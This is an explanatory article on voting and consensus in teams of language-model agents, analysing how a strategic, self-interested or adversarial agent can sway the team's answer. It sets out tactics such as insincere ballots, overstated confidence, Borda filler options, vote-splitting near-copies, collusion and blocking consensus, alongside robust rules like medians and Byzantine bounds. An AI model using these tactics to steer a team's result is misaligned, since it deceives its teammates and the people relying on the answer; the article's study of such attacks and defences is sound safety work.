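# Strategic members in voting and consensus among language-model agents

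## How teams of language-model agents reach one answer, and what a strategic member can do

A language model is a program that continues a given text piece by piece. A language-model agent is a language model with a role, a memory of earlier steps and, often, tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Developers sometimes put one question to several agents, called an agent team, and give the user a single answer. The team's aggregation rule is the procedure that turns its members' votes, rankings, scores or messages into one result.

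*Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that most frameworks for building teams of language-model agents assume every member shares the goal of the task. That assumption can fail if an attacker has altered one agent's instructions, or if an agent works for someone with a stake in the result. A strategic member votes, scores or argues to get the outcome it favours, whereas an honest member follows the protocol and reports its own judgment, right or wrong.

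Asking several agents can help in two ways. If the agents err independently, their wrong answers are spread out while votes collect on the right one. If they also read each other's work, one can catch another's mistake. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) attributes the reported gains mainly to different perspectives and mutual feedback, and adds that both are hard to measure. Copies of one model share training data and therefore many blind spots, so *RECONCILE* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) combines models from different companies. Commercial products follow the same reasoning. CIOL's *Perplexity's Model Council Aims to Fix the Model Choice Problem* describes a feature that sends a query to three models at once, on the ground that no single model is best at every task.

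### One question through each procedure

Suppose a program has crashed, and its owner asks a team of seven agents which of four recent code changes, A, B, C or D, was responsible. The right answer is A. Agents 1 to 6 are honest, but not all of them are right. They rank the changes from most to least likely culprit as follows: agent 1, A, B, C, D; agent 2, A, C, B, D; agent 3, A, B, D, C; agent 4, B, A, C, D; agent 5, B, A, D, C; and agent 6, C, B, A, D. Agent 7 also believes the order is A, B, C, D, but it wrote change A and wants the team to blame B.

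In the simplest procedure, a plurality vote, each agent independently names one option and the option with the most votes wins. If agent 7 votes for A, the option it judges best, A wins with four votes to two for B and one for C. If it votes for B instead, A and B tie at three. To break ties, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, fix an order of priority among the options in advance. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, hold another round of discussion and a new vote, which gives agent 7 another chance to speak.

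Some ballots collect more than a first choice. A Borda count gives each option points for its place in every ranking. With four options, first place earns three points, second two, third one and last none. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places and transfers each of its ballots to the next remaining option on that ballot. Other ranked rules are designed to find the Kemeny ranking, which has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the members' rankings. On an approval ballot, an agent ticks as many options as it likes. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues define a sincere approval ballot as one that ticks the top half of the voter's ranking. Kaesberg and colleagues also use a cumulative ballot, on which each agent divides up to 25 points among the options.

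The table shows the seven agents voting with each of these ballots. Ties go to the earlier letter. On the cumulative ballot, each honest agent gives 15 points to its first choice and 10 to its second.

| Ballot | Agent 7 honest | A against B | Agent 7 strategic | A against B | Winner now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | 4–2 | B | 3–3 | A, by tie-break |
| Borda | A, B, C, D | 17–15 | B, C, D, A | 14–16 | B |
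| Instant runoff | A, B, C, D | 4–3 | B, C, D, A | 3–4 | B |
| Approval | A and B | 6–6 (A, by tie-break) | B only | 5–6 | B |
| Cumulative | 15 to A, 10 to B | 80–70 | 25 to B | 65–85 | B |

Agent 7 can change the result here because the honest members are almost evenly split. If five of them had named A, its plurality vote would have had no effect. A member is pivotal if changing its vote would change the result, and a strategic ballot matters only when the member casting it is pivotal. This example cannot be used to rank the rules, because other sets of opinions would favour other ballots.

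Some teams score the answers instead. Tillmann describes a system that takes a majority vote on open-ended questions but averages the members' scores when the task asks for a number. Suppose six honest agents score two answers from 0 to 10, giving A 48 points in total and B 44. If agent 7 honestly gives A 8 and B 7, A wins with an average of 8.0 to about 7.3. If it gives A 0 and B 10, B wins with about 7.7 to 6.9. On this scale, one of seven scorers can move an average by at most 10/7 of a point. If the scale had no limits, one scorer could move the average any distance. The smallest share of corrupted inputs that can move a rule's result any distance is the rule's breakdown point.

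Averaging can also work on free text. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, convert each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They average the lists and return the answer whose list is closest to the average.

In a confidence-weighted vote each ballot counts in proportion to the confidence attached to it. Chen and colleagues ask every agent $i$ for an answer $a_i$ and a confidence $p_i$ between 0 and 1, and choose

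$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_i f(p_i)\,\mathbb{1}(a_i = a).$$

The rule adds up the weights of the agents that gave each candidate answer $a$ and picks the answer with the largest sum. The function $f$ corrects the stated confidences, because language models tend to overstate them. If agents 1 to 3 vote for A with confidence 0.6 each, and agents 4 and 5 vote for B with 0.5 each, then without the correction A has a weight of 1.8 and B has 1.0. If agent 7 votes for B with confidence 0.6, B reaches 1.6 and loses, but if agent 7 states a confidence of 1, B reaches 2.0 and wins.

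Ebrahimi and colleagues weight each agent by a credibility score that the system, rather than the agent, sets. Every agent starts with a score of, say, 0.5. After each question the system multiplies the score by $1 + \eta \cdot c \cdot r$, where $r$ is the team's reward (between −1 and 1), $c$ is the agent's estimated contribution to the answer and $\eta$ is a learning rate. An agent that contributes heavily to bad answers loses weight on later questions, provided that the system can recognize bad answers and identify which agents contributed to them.

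In all these procedures, members can work separately until the votes are counted. In a consensus protocol, they must talk until a set share of them, the quota, agrees. *L-MAD* (2026), a comparison of debate designs for legal reasoning, says that agents under consensus negotiate towards one conclusion during the debate, whereas voting keeps their lines of reasoning parallel until the final step. Many systems mix the two and let agents discuss before they vote. Tillmann reserves "consensus" for cases in which nobody disagrees, while Kaesberg and colleagues use it for three quotas: more than half, more than 66 per cent, and everyone. For seven agents, that means four, five or seven. In their protocol, agents take turns answering and indicating whether they agree with the previous message, until enough of them agree.

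In the last family of methods, one model reads all the answers and writes the verdict. This model may be a judge, a coordinator or a synthesiser. In the LLM Council, a hobby project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, four models answer separately and then assess each other's anonymised answers. According to VentureBeat's *A weekend vibe code hack by Andrej Karpathy quietly sketches the missing*, a "chairman" model then receives the question, the answers and the peer rankings, and composes the final text. Such a model doesn't have to follow the vote count. If the other agents are split three to three, it may give more weight to agent 7's explanation than to their six short answers. If the strategic member is itself the judge, it can decide the outcome alone. Even an honest judge may favour its own answer. In Karpathy's default set-up, Google's Gemini 3 was both a panel member and the chairman,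 so its own answer was among those it assessed.

### Kinds of member

A member can damage the team's answer without intending to. Agents 4 and 5, for example, are mistaken. Ebrahimi and colleagues treat such low-performing agents as a separate problem from adversarial ones, though their credibility weights apply to both. A stubborn member keeps a large weight on its starting opinion during discussion, whatever the others write. It can be honest, and even right. Ju and colleagues give one of the well-meaning agents in their consensus game a stubborn profile, alongside a suggestible one and a neutral one. A member may also show self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own answer higher than others rate it, even while trying to score fairly.

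A member acts strategically when it deliberately reports something other than its judgment. Agent 7 is self-interested in that it has a private goal, here a clean record, and does not otherwise care whether the team errs. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues call a submitted ballot a profitable manipulation if the voter prefers the outcome it produces to the outcome of a sincere ballot, which follows the voter's true preferences. Suppose agent 7 would most like the team to blame D, then B, then C, and A least of all. If it votes sincerely for D under plurality, A wins with three votes to B's two. A vote for B produces a tie, and would be profitable if the tie-break order put B before A. "Sincere" here is weaker than "honest", since even the vote for D hides agent 7's judgment that A caused the crash.

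An adversarial member tries to make the team reach a wrong answer or no answer. Any wrong answer would satisfy it, so it can join whichever wrong option already has the most support, whereas a self-interested member may have to argue for a preferred option that has little support.

Strategic members can collude. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on agent systems, models collusion by adding instructions to several agents' prompts telling them to cooperate towards the attacker's goal. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (2025) separates explicit collusion, in which agents exchange strategic information, from implicit collusion, in which they settle on matching strategies without communicating. If agent 6 joined agent 7 in voting for B, B would win under plurality by four votes to three, without a tie-break.

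These types can look identical from the outside. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) distinguishes faulty agents, which follow the protocol but err, from adversarial ones, which depart from it, and assumes that the remaining agents cannot tell them apart. Distributed computing, the study of how networked machines coordinate, avoids the question of motive by assuming the worst of a misbehaving agent. Such an agent, called Byzantine, may behave in any way, through fault or malice, and may even send different messages to different recipients. A classical theorem, which *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) takes as its starting point, concerns deterministic agents that can all communicate directly. A procedure that guarantees agreement among $N$ such agents when $B$ of them misbehave exists if and only if $N \geq 3B + 1$, so a team of seven can tolerate two. The theorem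 covers agents that execute a designed algorithm exactly, and language models given prompts do not do this. It also guarantees only that the agents agree, and their answer may still be wrong.

### Four channels of influence

Of the ways a strategic member can influence the result, its ballot has the clearest limit. Agent 7 controls one of seven votes under plurality and 25 of 175 points on a cumulative ballot. Its power also depends on what it knows about the other ballots. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues show the voter every other ballot to test whether it can find a manipulation at all, but a member that votes at the same time as the others has to guess how they will vote.

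Messages have no such limit, because a persuasive message can change the six other ballots. In the formal model of Ju and colleagues, each agent produces a message and a declared decision in every round, and a strategic member can choose them separately. The final count includes only the well-meaning agents' decisions, so the strategic member can succeed only by persuading them through misleading arguments, selective agreement, framing, or deliberate vagueness. A declared decision can also persuade others who see it early, since three visible votes for B give them a reason to choose B. How far a message spreads depends on the communication graph, which specifies which agents read which others' messages.

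The answers that agents propose matter because they become the options the group chooses from. In the debates that Kaesberg and colleagues describe, the first agent drafts a solution and the next may improve it or offer another, so the agent that speaks first sets the starting point. On an open question, agent 7 could also propose a near-copy of the right answer, such as "change A together with a server setting". If one of A's three honest supporters switches to the near-copy and agent 7 votes for B, then B wins with three votes to A's two, even though no one has been newly persuaded that B caused the crash.

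In the system of Chen and colleagues, an agent's reported confidence sets the weight of its vote, and the other agents see it alongside the answer and explanation before they revise. An agent that overstates its confidence can therefore gain voting weight and make its argument look stronger.

The procedure that designers choose determines which of these channels a strategic member can use. In an independent plurality vote on a fixed list, agent 7 can only cast a ballot. A consensus protocol also lets it send messages and usually contribute to drafts. When a single judge decides, agent 7 has no ballot, but the judge reads its proposed answer directly.

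### Imposing, overturning and blocking

Agent 7 imposes an answer when it gets the team to return the one it chose. It overturns a right answer when it causes a team that would have returned A to return something else. Blocking means that the team returns nothing before its time runs out. Imposing and overturning often happen together, as in the table, but either can happen without the other. If the honest members were already heading for C and agent 7 moves them to B, it has imposed an answer without overturning a right one. An adversarial member that spreads doubt about A until C wins has overturned a right answer without choosing the replacement.

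Ju and colleagues build two attacks with different aims. In a game where agents must gather at one position on a line, the insider is rewarded when the others fail to meet. In a debate over multiple-choice questions, it is rewarded when the honest majority settles on a wrong option fixed beforehand. Testing an attack designed for one aim reveals little about the other.

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) sorts results in a similar way. In each round, every agent sends a proposed number and a justification, then votes on whether to stop. The run ends once two thirds of all agents vote to stop. Consensus is valid if all honest agents hold the same number and one of them proposed it at the start. It is invalid if the run stops without meeting that condition, and there is no consensus if the rounds run out. "Invalid" is broader than imposition because it includes runs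 that stop while the honest agents still disagree. A strategic member can help cause this by voting to stop too early.

The quota determines how many other agents agent 7 needs to impose B or block A. To impose B by agreement, it needs three others to join it under a majority quota, four under a two-thirds quota and all six under unanimity. To block A, it needs three other dissenters under a majority quota, two under two thirds and none under unanimity. A higher quota therefore makes it harder to impose an answer but easier to veto one. Plurality voting allows a weaker form of veto, because where ties lead to another round, agent 7 can recreate the three–three tie as long as no other agent changes its vote.

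The effect of blocking consensus depends on what the system does when members fail to agree. Almost every system that Tillmann reviews stops after a fixed number of rounds, and some then let a majority vote or a judge decide. A member that cannot win the discussion but expects a better result from the judge has a reason to hold out.

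## What voting theory says about a single strategic ballot

When members vote without talking, a strategic member can use only its ballot. The oldest theorem about such votes explains why a team might beat a single agent in the first place. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published it in 1785, and Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it with two premises. Each voter has the same probability $p$, above one half, of picking the right one of two options, and the voters are right or wrong independently of each other. The probability that the majority is right then rises as the group grows and approaches certainty. For an odd number $n$ of voters it is

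$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ voters are right, and the sum covers every $k$ that makes a majority.

### One voter who is always wrong

If three agents vote independently and each is right with probability 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.49 × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784. If an adversarial member that always votes for the wrong option replaces one of them, the majority is right only when both honest agents are right, which has probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.490.

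A team of five with one such member needs three of its four honest agents to be right, which has probability 0.4116 + 0.2401 = 0.652. A team of seven needs four of its six honest agents to be right, which has probability 0.3241 + 0.3025 + 0.1176 = 0.744.

| Team size | All honest | One always wrong | Loss | Chance that the other members split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.490 | 0.294 | 0.420 |
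| 5 | 0.837 | 0.652 | 0.185 | 0.265 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 0.744 | 0.130 | 0.185 |

The loss follows from the last column. One ballot decides the result only when the other six split evenly, which happens with probability 0.185. In those cases an honest seventh agent would have voted for the right option 70 per cent of the time, so the loss is 0.185 × 0.7 = 0.130. This is also the flip rate, the share of cases in which replacing one honest member with a strategic one changes the team's result.

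A single honest agent is right with probability 0.7. A team of three or five with one adversarial member does worse than that, and a team of seven does only slightly better. In a team of 21, the adversary lowers the probability of a correct answer by only about 0.02. These figures assume two options. With more options, honest agents' mistakes may be spread over several wrong answers, so the right answer can win with less than half the votes.

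### Shared errors

Copies of one model break the independence premise even if they never communicate, because they share nearly everything that influences their votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on jury theorems explains that secret voting does not solve this problem, because anything that influences several voters at once, such as shared evidence or a shared way of framing the problem, makes them more likely to be right or wrong together.

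*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the size of the effect. If the average correlation between two agents' correctness is $\rho$, the share of correct votes among $N$ agents has variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr).$$

With $\rho = 0$, the variance of the vote share shrinks towards zero as agents join. With $\rho = 0.5$, the vote share of seven agents is as variable as that of 1.75 independent agents, and adding more agents never makes it less variable than that of two independent agents.

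Suppose instead that on half the questions all the honest copies give the same answer, which is right 70 per cent of the time, while on the other half they err independently. A majority of seven honest agents is then right with probability 0.787 instead of 0.874, and even an unlimited number would reach only 0.85. With one always-wrong member, the probability is 0.595 for a team of three, 0.676 for five and 0.722 for seven. That member lowers the probability for the team of seven by 0.065, half the loss when all errors are independent. The loss is smaller because on half the questions the member cannot outvote six identical ballots, whether they are right or wrong.

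Shared difficulty can instead make an even split more likely. If a team of 15 faces equal numbers of easy questions, which each agent gets right 90 per cent of the time, and hard ones, which each gets right half the time, average accuracy is still 0.7. Yet the 14 members other than the strategic one split evenly on 10.5 per cent of questions, against 6.2 per cent if all the questions were equally hard. Nearly all of those splits fall on the hard questions, so a strategic member that can recognise them knows where its ballot is most likely to decide the outcome.

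*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives a formula for the error that remains however many models vote, when a shared hidden factor pushes them towards the same mistakes. If each model is right with probability $\alpha$ and the hidden scores that determine their errors have correlation $\rho$, the remaining error is $\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)/\sqrt{\rho}\bigr)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. For $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\rho = 0.5$, this is about 23 per cent. At $\rho = 1$ it is 30 per cent, the same as for a single model.

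In measurements, real models often make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but their majority vote scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905. A team that does not know in advance which model is best cannot just use that one. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three classifiers that ran on the same model but received the input in different forms. Their accuracies were 84.7, 85.2 and 86.7 per cent, and their majority vote reached 87.7. If their errors had been independent, at least two of the three would have been right about 94 per cent of the time.

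Mixing models from different companies should reduce the correlation, but the evidence for how much is indirect. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) examined 57,477 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people judge pairs of model answers. Pairs from the same model family tied in 34.9 per cent of cases, and pairs from different families in 28.8 per cent. A tie means that a person found the two answers equally good, which doesn't show that the models made the same mistake.

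The competence premise can fail too. When the evidence on a question is misleading, each agent may be more likely to be wrong than right, and adding agents then makes the team less accurate. If $p$ falls to 0.4, the majority of seven honest agents is right only 29 per cent of the time. Open-ended tasks may not meet the premise at all. When Maryanskyy and colleagues had a mixed team choose among its own answers by majority vote, the chosen answers did no better than those of a single model, with a win rate of 0.496. Their explanation is that "right" has no clear meaning on such tasks.

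### Two theorems about insincere ballots

The jury theorem takes voters' accuracy as given. Two later theorems concern whether a voter can gain by casting a ballot that misstates its preferences.

Under majority rule with two options, a voter cannot gain by voting for the option they like less. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only method for two options that meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* sets out. Swapping ballots between voters changes nothing (anonymity). Swapping the two options on every ballot swaps them in the result (neutrality). An option that everyone ranks below the other does not win (unanimity). If an option is winning or tied and gains support, it wins outright (positive responsiveness). Positive responsiveness also means that a vote for the option one dislikes can only help that option. Any other method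 violates at least one of the four conditions. The credibility weights of Ebrahimi and colleagues, for instance, violate anonymity.

May's theorem does not protect against a member with bad aims. An adversarial member prefers the wrong option, so it votes for that option sincerely, and every loss in the first table comes from such a ballot. The theorem also applies only to votes between two options. Premise voting is meant to stay within that limit by having a team vote yes or no on each step of an argument.

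Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved a theorem about voting rules that turn voters' rankings into a single winner without using chance, let at least three options win, and accept any ranking from any voter. Every such rule either lets one fixed voter decide every outcome or allows some situation in which a voter gets a result it prefers by submitting a false ranking. The theorem does not show that such situations are common or easy to find.

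A voter usually needs to know the other ballots to find a strategic ballot that helps them. John Bartholdi and colleagues argued in 1989 that computation could be a second obstacle, since under some voting rules the search might take an impractical amount of work. Computation is hardly an obstacle for a small agent team. Four options have 24 possible rankings, and a strategic member with a code interpreter can test them all against its guess of the other votes.

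Shah's university lecture slides, *CSC304 L15*, list two ways around the theorem: using chance and restricting what voters may prefer. The simplest rule that uses chance draws one ballot at random and follows it. Nobody gains by misstating a first choice, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn. However, this rule can be less accurate than majority voting. In a team of six honest agents with accuracy 0.7 and one agent that is always wrong, the drawn ballot is right with probability 6/7 × 0.7 = 0.6, compared with 0.744 for a majority vote.

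### A Borda count that one ballot overturns

When members are honest, the Borda count has the advantage of using each agent's whole ranking, but this also gives a strategic member more to misstate. Suppose five agents rank four options. Three submit A, B, C, D and two submit B, A, C, D. A has 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 13 points and B has 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12, so A wins. If one of B's two supporters submits B, C, D, A instead, B keeps its 12 points, A drops to 11, and B wins, although three agents still rank A first.

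The same ballot does not change the result under plurality, where A leads 3–2 before and after, or under pairwise majority voting, which compares options two at a time. The manipulator already ranked B above A, so moving A further down gives B no extra vote against A.

Weak options make the Borda trick possible. A voter can separate A and B by only one point if they are the only options, but by $m-1$ points if there are $m$ options and the voter ranks all the others between them. In the example, A and B would have tied 7–7 without D, so including D, which every honest member ranks last, gives the manipulator the point it needs. Longer lists make the problem worse. Suppose eight of nine agents rank A first and B second among ten options, and the ninth ranks B first and A last. B then wins by 73 points to 72.

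That matters for agent teams because members often write the list of options. A strategic member that can propose answers can add fillers and rank them above the favourite. Borda results can also shift when other voters change their minds about an option that cannot win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on voting methods gives an example with seven voters who all rank a fourth option, X, last. A wins with 15 points, ahead of B with 14 and C with 13. If four voters move X up without changing the order of the other three, the result reverses to C, B, A.

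Donald Saari, a mathematician who defends Borda's method, points out that it is the least manipulable of the rules that give points by rank, a family that includes plurality. He counts the sets of ballots in which a small share of voters can change the result, and Borda has the fewest. His count covers all possible sets of ballots, but agents answering a factual question probably produce a narrower range, with most of them agreeing on the two strongest answers and ranking the weak ones last, as in the examples above. Saari's result is therefore a weak reason to prefer Borda for agent teams that may contain a strategic member.

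Pairwise majority has a different weakness in that it may produce no winner. The votes can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If every ranking is equally likely, seven voters choosing among five options will have no winner in 21.5 per cent of cases. That assumption overstates the risk for agents that mostly agree, but a designer still needs a fallback rule, and a strategic member may gain by creating a cycle to trigger it.

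When a group votes on options in pairs, one pair after another, and eliminates each loser, whoever sets the order can also influence the result. Suppose three agents rank four options, from best to worst, as B, D, C, A; A, B, D, C; and C, A, B, D. If a coordinator puts A against B, then the winner against C, and then the winner against D, D wins, although all three agents rank B above D.

### Quotas

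A higher quota makes an answer harder to impose and easier to block. In a team of $n$ members with a quota of $q$ votes, any $q$ members can impose an answer and any $n-q+1$ can block one, so the two numbers add up to $n+1$. When the vote must be unanimous ($q = n$), any single member can block an answer.

The next table applies this to seven agents that vote once between two options, without discussion. Honest agents are again right with probability 0.7. Each cell gives the probabilities that the team adopts the right answer, adopts the wrong one, or reaches no decision.

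| Votes needed | All honest: right / wrong / none | One always wrong: right / wrong / none |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.874 / 0.126 / 0 | 0.744 / 0.256 / 0 |
| 5 | 0.647 / 0.029 / 0.324 | 0.420 / 0.070 / 0.509 |
| 6 | 0.329 / 0.004 / 0.667 | 0.118 / 0.011 / 0.871 |
| 7 | 0.082 / under 0.001 / 0.917 | 0 / 0.001 / 0.999 |

With a quota of five, a team with an adversarial member returns fewer wrong answers (7 per cent) than an entirely honest team does under simple majority (13 per cent), but it leaves half the questions undecided. The higher quota is attractive if undecided questions go to a person who can check them. If they go to a judge that the strategic member can influence, that member can target the judge instead of the vote.

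The best voting threshold also depends on how harmful each kind of error is and on how often members make the same errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a model of correlated voting to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, then used it to choose thresholds for cases where accepting something false and rejecting something true are not equally harmful. Correlation can change which threshold gives the lowest expected loss, so a quota that suits independent voters may be wrong for copies of a single model. The fitted votes came from models that were not trying to mislead anyone, and a strategic member would shift the best threshold again.

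### Counting votes without a trusted counter

The calculations so far assume that everyone sees the same ballots. The bound of $3f+1$ members for $f$ Byzantine agents applies to teams whose members each count the votes themselves and may have received different ballots.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows why three agents cannot guarantee agreement if one of them is Byzantine. One agent sends its vote to the other two. Honest receivers must settle on the same value, and if the sender is honest, it must be the value that was sent. In the first case, the sender is honest and tells both receivers "A", but the second receiver is Byzantine and claims to have heard "B". The first receiver must settle on A. In the second case, the sender is Byzantine and tells the first receiver "A" and the second "B", which the second truthfully reports. The first receiver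 has seen the same messages as before, so it settles on A again. By the same reasoning, the second settles on B, so the two honest agents disagree.

A fourth agent solves the problem. Each of the three receivers passes on what it heard, then takes the majority of the three values it holds. If one receiver lies about an honest sender's vote, the other two values outweigh the lie. If the sender lies, all three receivers are honest and hold the same three values, so they reach the same result. For larger numbers, the proof groups the members into three blocs of at most $f$ and shows that a method for $3f$ members would yield a method for three, which cannot exist. Settling for approximate agreement, such as a number within a given margin, does not lower the requirement.

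The bound holds when messages arrive unaltered, the receiver knows who sent each one and notices if one is missing, and a sender can claim anything about what it heard from others. Lamport and colleagues show that if agents sign their messages so that nobody can forge or alter them, honest members can agree despite any number of Byzantine ones, because two contradictory signed messages expose the sender. A team also does not need $3f+1$ members if they send their ballots to one trusted program that counts them once, as in many agent frameworks.

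Lamport and colleagues remark that a few traitors can sway a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, "in which case neither decision could be called bad". That is reasonable for a choice between attack and retreat on uncertain evidence, but not for a factual question, where one side of a 3–3 split is wrong. Six honest agents with accuracy 0.7 split evenly 18.5 per cent of the time.

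### The median, where lying does not pay

The other way around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is to restrict members' preferences, which works when the options lie on a line. A member has single-peaked preferences if it has one favourite point and likes other points less the further they lie from it in either direction. If the team returns the median of the members' reported favourites, a member with such preferences can't get a better result by misreporting its own.

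Suppose the crash from the first example also destroyed some data, and seven agents estimate how many minutes' worth. The six honest estimates are 20, 25, 30, 34, 38 and 45. Agent 7 wants the team's answer to be 50. If the team uses the median, the answer is 34 whether agent 7 reports 50 or 500, because only the position of its report in the order counts. A report below 34 lowers the median, but never below 30, so the answer always stays between the two middle honest estimates. If the team used the average instead, agent 7 could get exactly 50 by reporting 158. The median's breakdown point describes how many false reports it can absorb.

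The guarantee concerns the incentive to misstate a preference, so it has the same gap as May's theorem. Agent 7's favourite answer was 50, whatever it believed about the data, and the rule protected the team only by limiting how far that report could move the result. A member that wants the estimate to be badly wrong in either direction falls outside the condition because it has no single peak, and it may do best by reporting the extreme on the more damaging side. Many questions put to agent teams also have answers that don't fall along a line. For example, the four code changes that might have caused the crash have no natural order, so there is no middle one for the team to choose.

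## How many bad scores or rankings a combining rule can withstand

Agent 7 could not move the median estimate of the lost data to 50 minutes. A rule's breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted inputs that can move its result arbitrarily far, measures this protection against both strategic and faulty members.

### Breakdown points of four averages

If $n$ agents each report a number on an unbounded scale, a single bad report can move the mean any distance, so the mean's breakdown point is $1/n$, the lowest possible.

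The median of seven reports is the fourth in order. If three reports are bad and all lie far above the honest ones, the median is still the largest honest report. If four are bad, the median is a bad report. The breakdown point is therefore 4/7, and it approaches one half as the team grows. No rule that treats all members alike can do much better, because once half the reports are bad, there is no way to tell from the numbers which half is honest.

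A trimmed mean drops the $k$ lowest and the $k$ highest reports and averages the rest. As long as no more than $k$ reports are bad, every remaining report lies between the lowest and the highest honest report. With $k+1$ bad reports on the same side, one remains and can move the average any distance. The breakdown point is $(k+1)/n$, which for seven agents is 2/7 if the rule drops one report at each end and 3/7 if it drops two. To choose $k$, the designer has to guess the number of bad members in advance.

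Some teams score each answer on several criteria, so that every evaluator (an agent that scores answers) submits a list of numbers, or vector. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the submitted vectors. With only one criterion it is the ordinary median. To find its breakdown point, suppose that $q$ of the $n$ vectors are bad and that all the honest ones lie within a distance $R$ of some point $c$. Moving from $c$ to a point $z$ at distance $D$ adds at least $D-2R$ to the distance from each honest vector and saves at most $D$ on each bad one. The point $z$ can be the geometric median only if the savings cover the additions, so $(n-q)(D-2R) \le qD$, which rearranges to

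$$D \le \frac{2(n-q)}{n-2q}\,R.$$

The limit is finite whenever fewer than half the vectors are bad, so the geometric median has the same breakdown point as the median. The limit grows quickly as the bad share nears one half. With seven evaluators and an honest radius of $R$, the result can be at most $2.4R$ from $c$ with one bad vector, $3.3R$ with two, and $8R$ with three.

### Scores with a fixed range

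On a fixed scale, such as 0 to 1, even the mean never breaks down in this sense. A team that uses scores to choose between answers needs a different measure, the smallest share of bad scorers that can change the winner.

When a team averages its scores, the share of bad evaluators needed to change the winner depends on the honest evaluators' margin. Suppose the honest evaluators score A higher than B by $d$ on average, and every bad evaluator gives A 0 and B 1. B wins when the bad share of the team exceeds $d/(1+d)$, because each bad evaluator takes a full point from A's total lead and each honest one adds $d$ on average. With a margin of 0.1, B wins if more than about 9 per cent of the evaluators are bad. With a margin of 0.5, B wins if more than a third are.

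Suppose six evaluators give A 0.8 and B 0.7, and a seventh, bad evaluator gives A 0 and B 1. That one evaluator, 14 per cent of the group, is enough to change the mean's choice from A to B. The table extends the example to more bad evaluators among the seven. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest score for each option.

| Bad evaluators out of seven | Mean, A–B | Trimmed mean, A–B | Median, A–B |
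|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.686–0.743 | 0.80–0.70 | 0.8–0.7 |
| 2 | 0.571–0.786 | 0.64–0.76 | 0.8–0.7 |
| 3 | 0.457–0.829 | 0.48–0.82 | 0.8–0.7 |
| 4 | 0.343–0.871 | 0.32–0.88 | 0–1 |

The median looks stronger here than it often is, because the honest evaluators agree exactly. Suppose instead that the six honest evaluators give A 0.5, 0.7, 0.75, 0.9, 0.95 and 1, and give B, in the same order, 0.4, 0.5, 0.65, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. The honest averages are still 0.8 and 0.7. When the seventh evaluator adds a 0 for A and a 1 for B, A's median falls to 0.75 and B's rises to 0.8, so B wins. The trimmed mean is 0.76 for both answers.

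All six honest evaluators in that example scored A above B. They differed mainly in how generously they used the scale, and a rule that combines A's scores separately from B's mixes up generosity with preference. If the team had only asked each evaluator which answer was better, A would have won six to one. Rankings avoid the scale problem but have a different weakness.

### Rankings and near-ties

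Rankings cannot move arbitrarily far either, since the farthest a ranking can get from another is its exact reverse. Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, therefore replace the single breakdown point with a breakdown function. For a set of ballots $p$ and a rule $T$, it gives the smallest share of ballots that an attacker must change to move the result by at least $\delta$:

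$$\varepsilon^*(\delta) = \inf\Bigl\{\varepsilon > 0 : \sup_{q:\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le\varepsilon} d\bigl(T(p),T(q)\bigr) \ge \delta\Bigr\}.$$

Here $q$ is the set of ballots after the attack, $\mathrm{TV}$ (total variation) measures how much $q$ differs from $p$, and $d$ is the share of pairs of options that the two results put in opposite orders. Four options make six pairs, so swapping two adjacent options in the result gives $\delta = 1/6$ and reversing the whole ranking gives $\delta = 1$.

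The breakdown function applies to any rule that returns a ranking "in the middle" of the ballots. Three common rules do this with different measures of distance: the Kemeny ranking minimises pairwise disagreements, the Borda ranking minimises squared differences in position, and the footrule median minimises absolute differences in position. Goibert and colleagues prove a lower limit on the breakdown function for all three, and an upper limit for Kemeny based on an attack that moves ballots from the winning ranking to its reverse. When they compared the three rules on one set of ballots over four options, none was safer than the others at every $\delta$. Less than 5 per cent corruption could reverse half or more of the pairs in the Kemeny ranking. For Borda and the footrule median they plotted only the lower limits, which give the minimum corruption an attacker would need. The comparison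 therefore gives a designer little reason to prefer one of the three.

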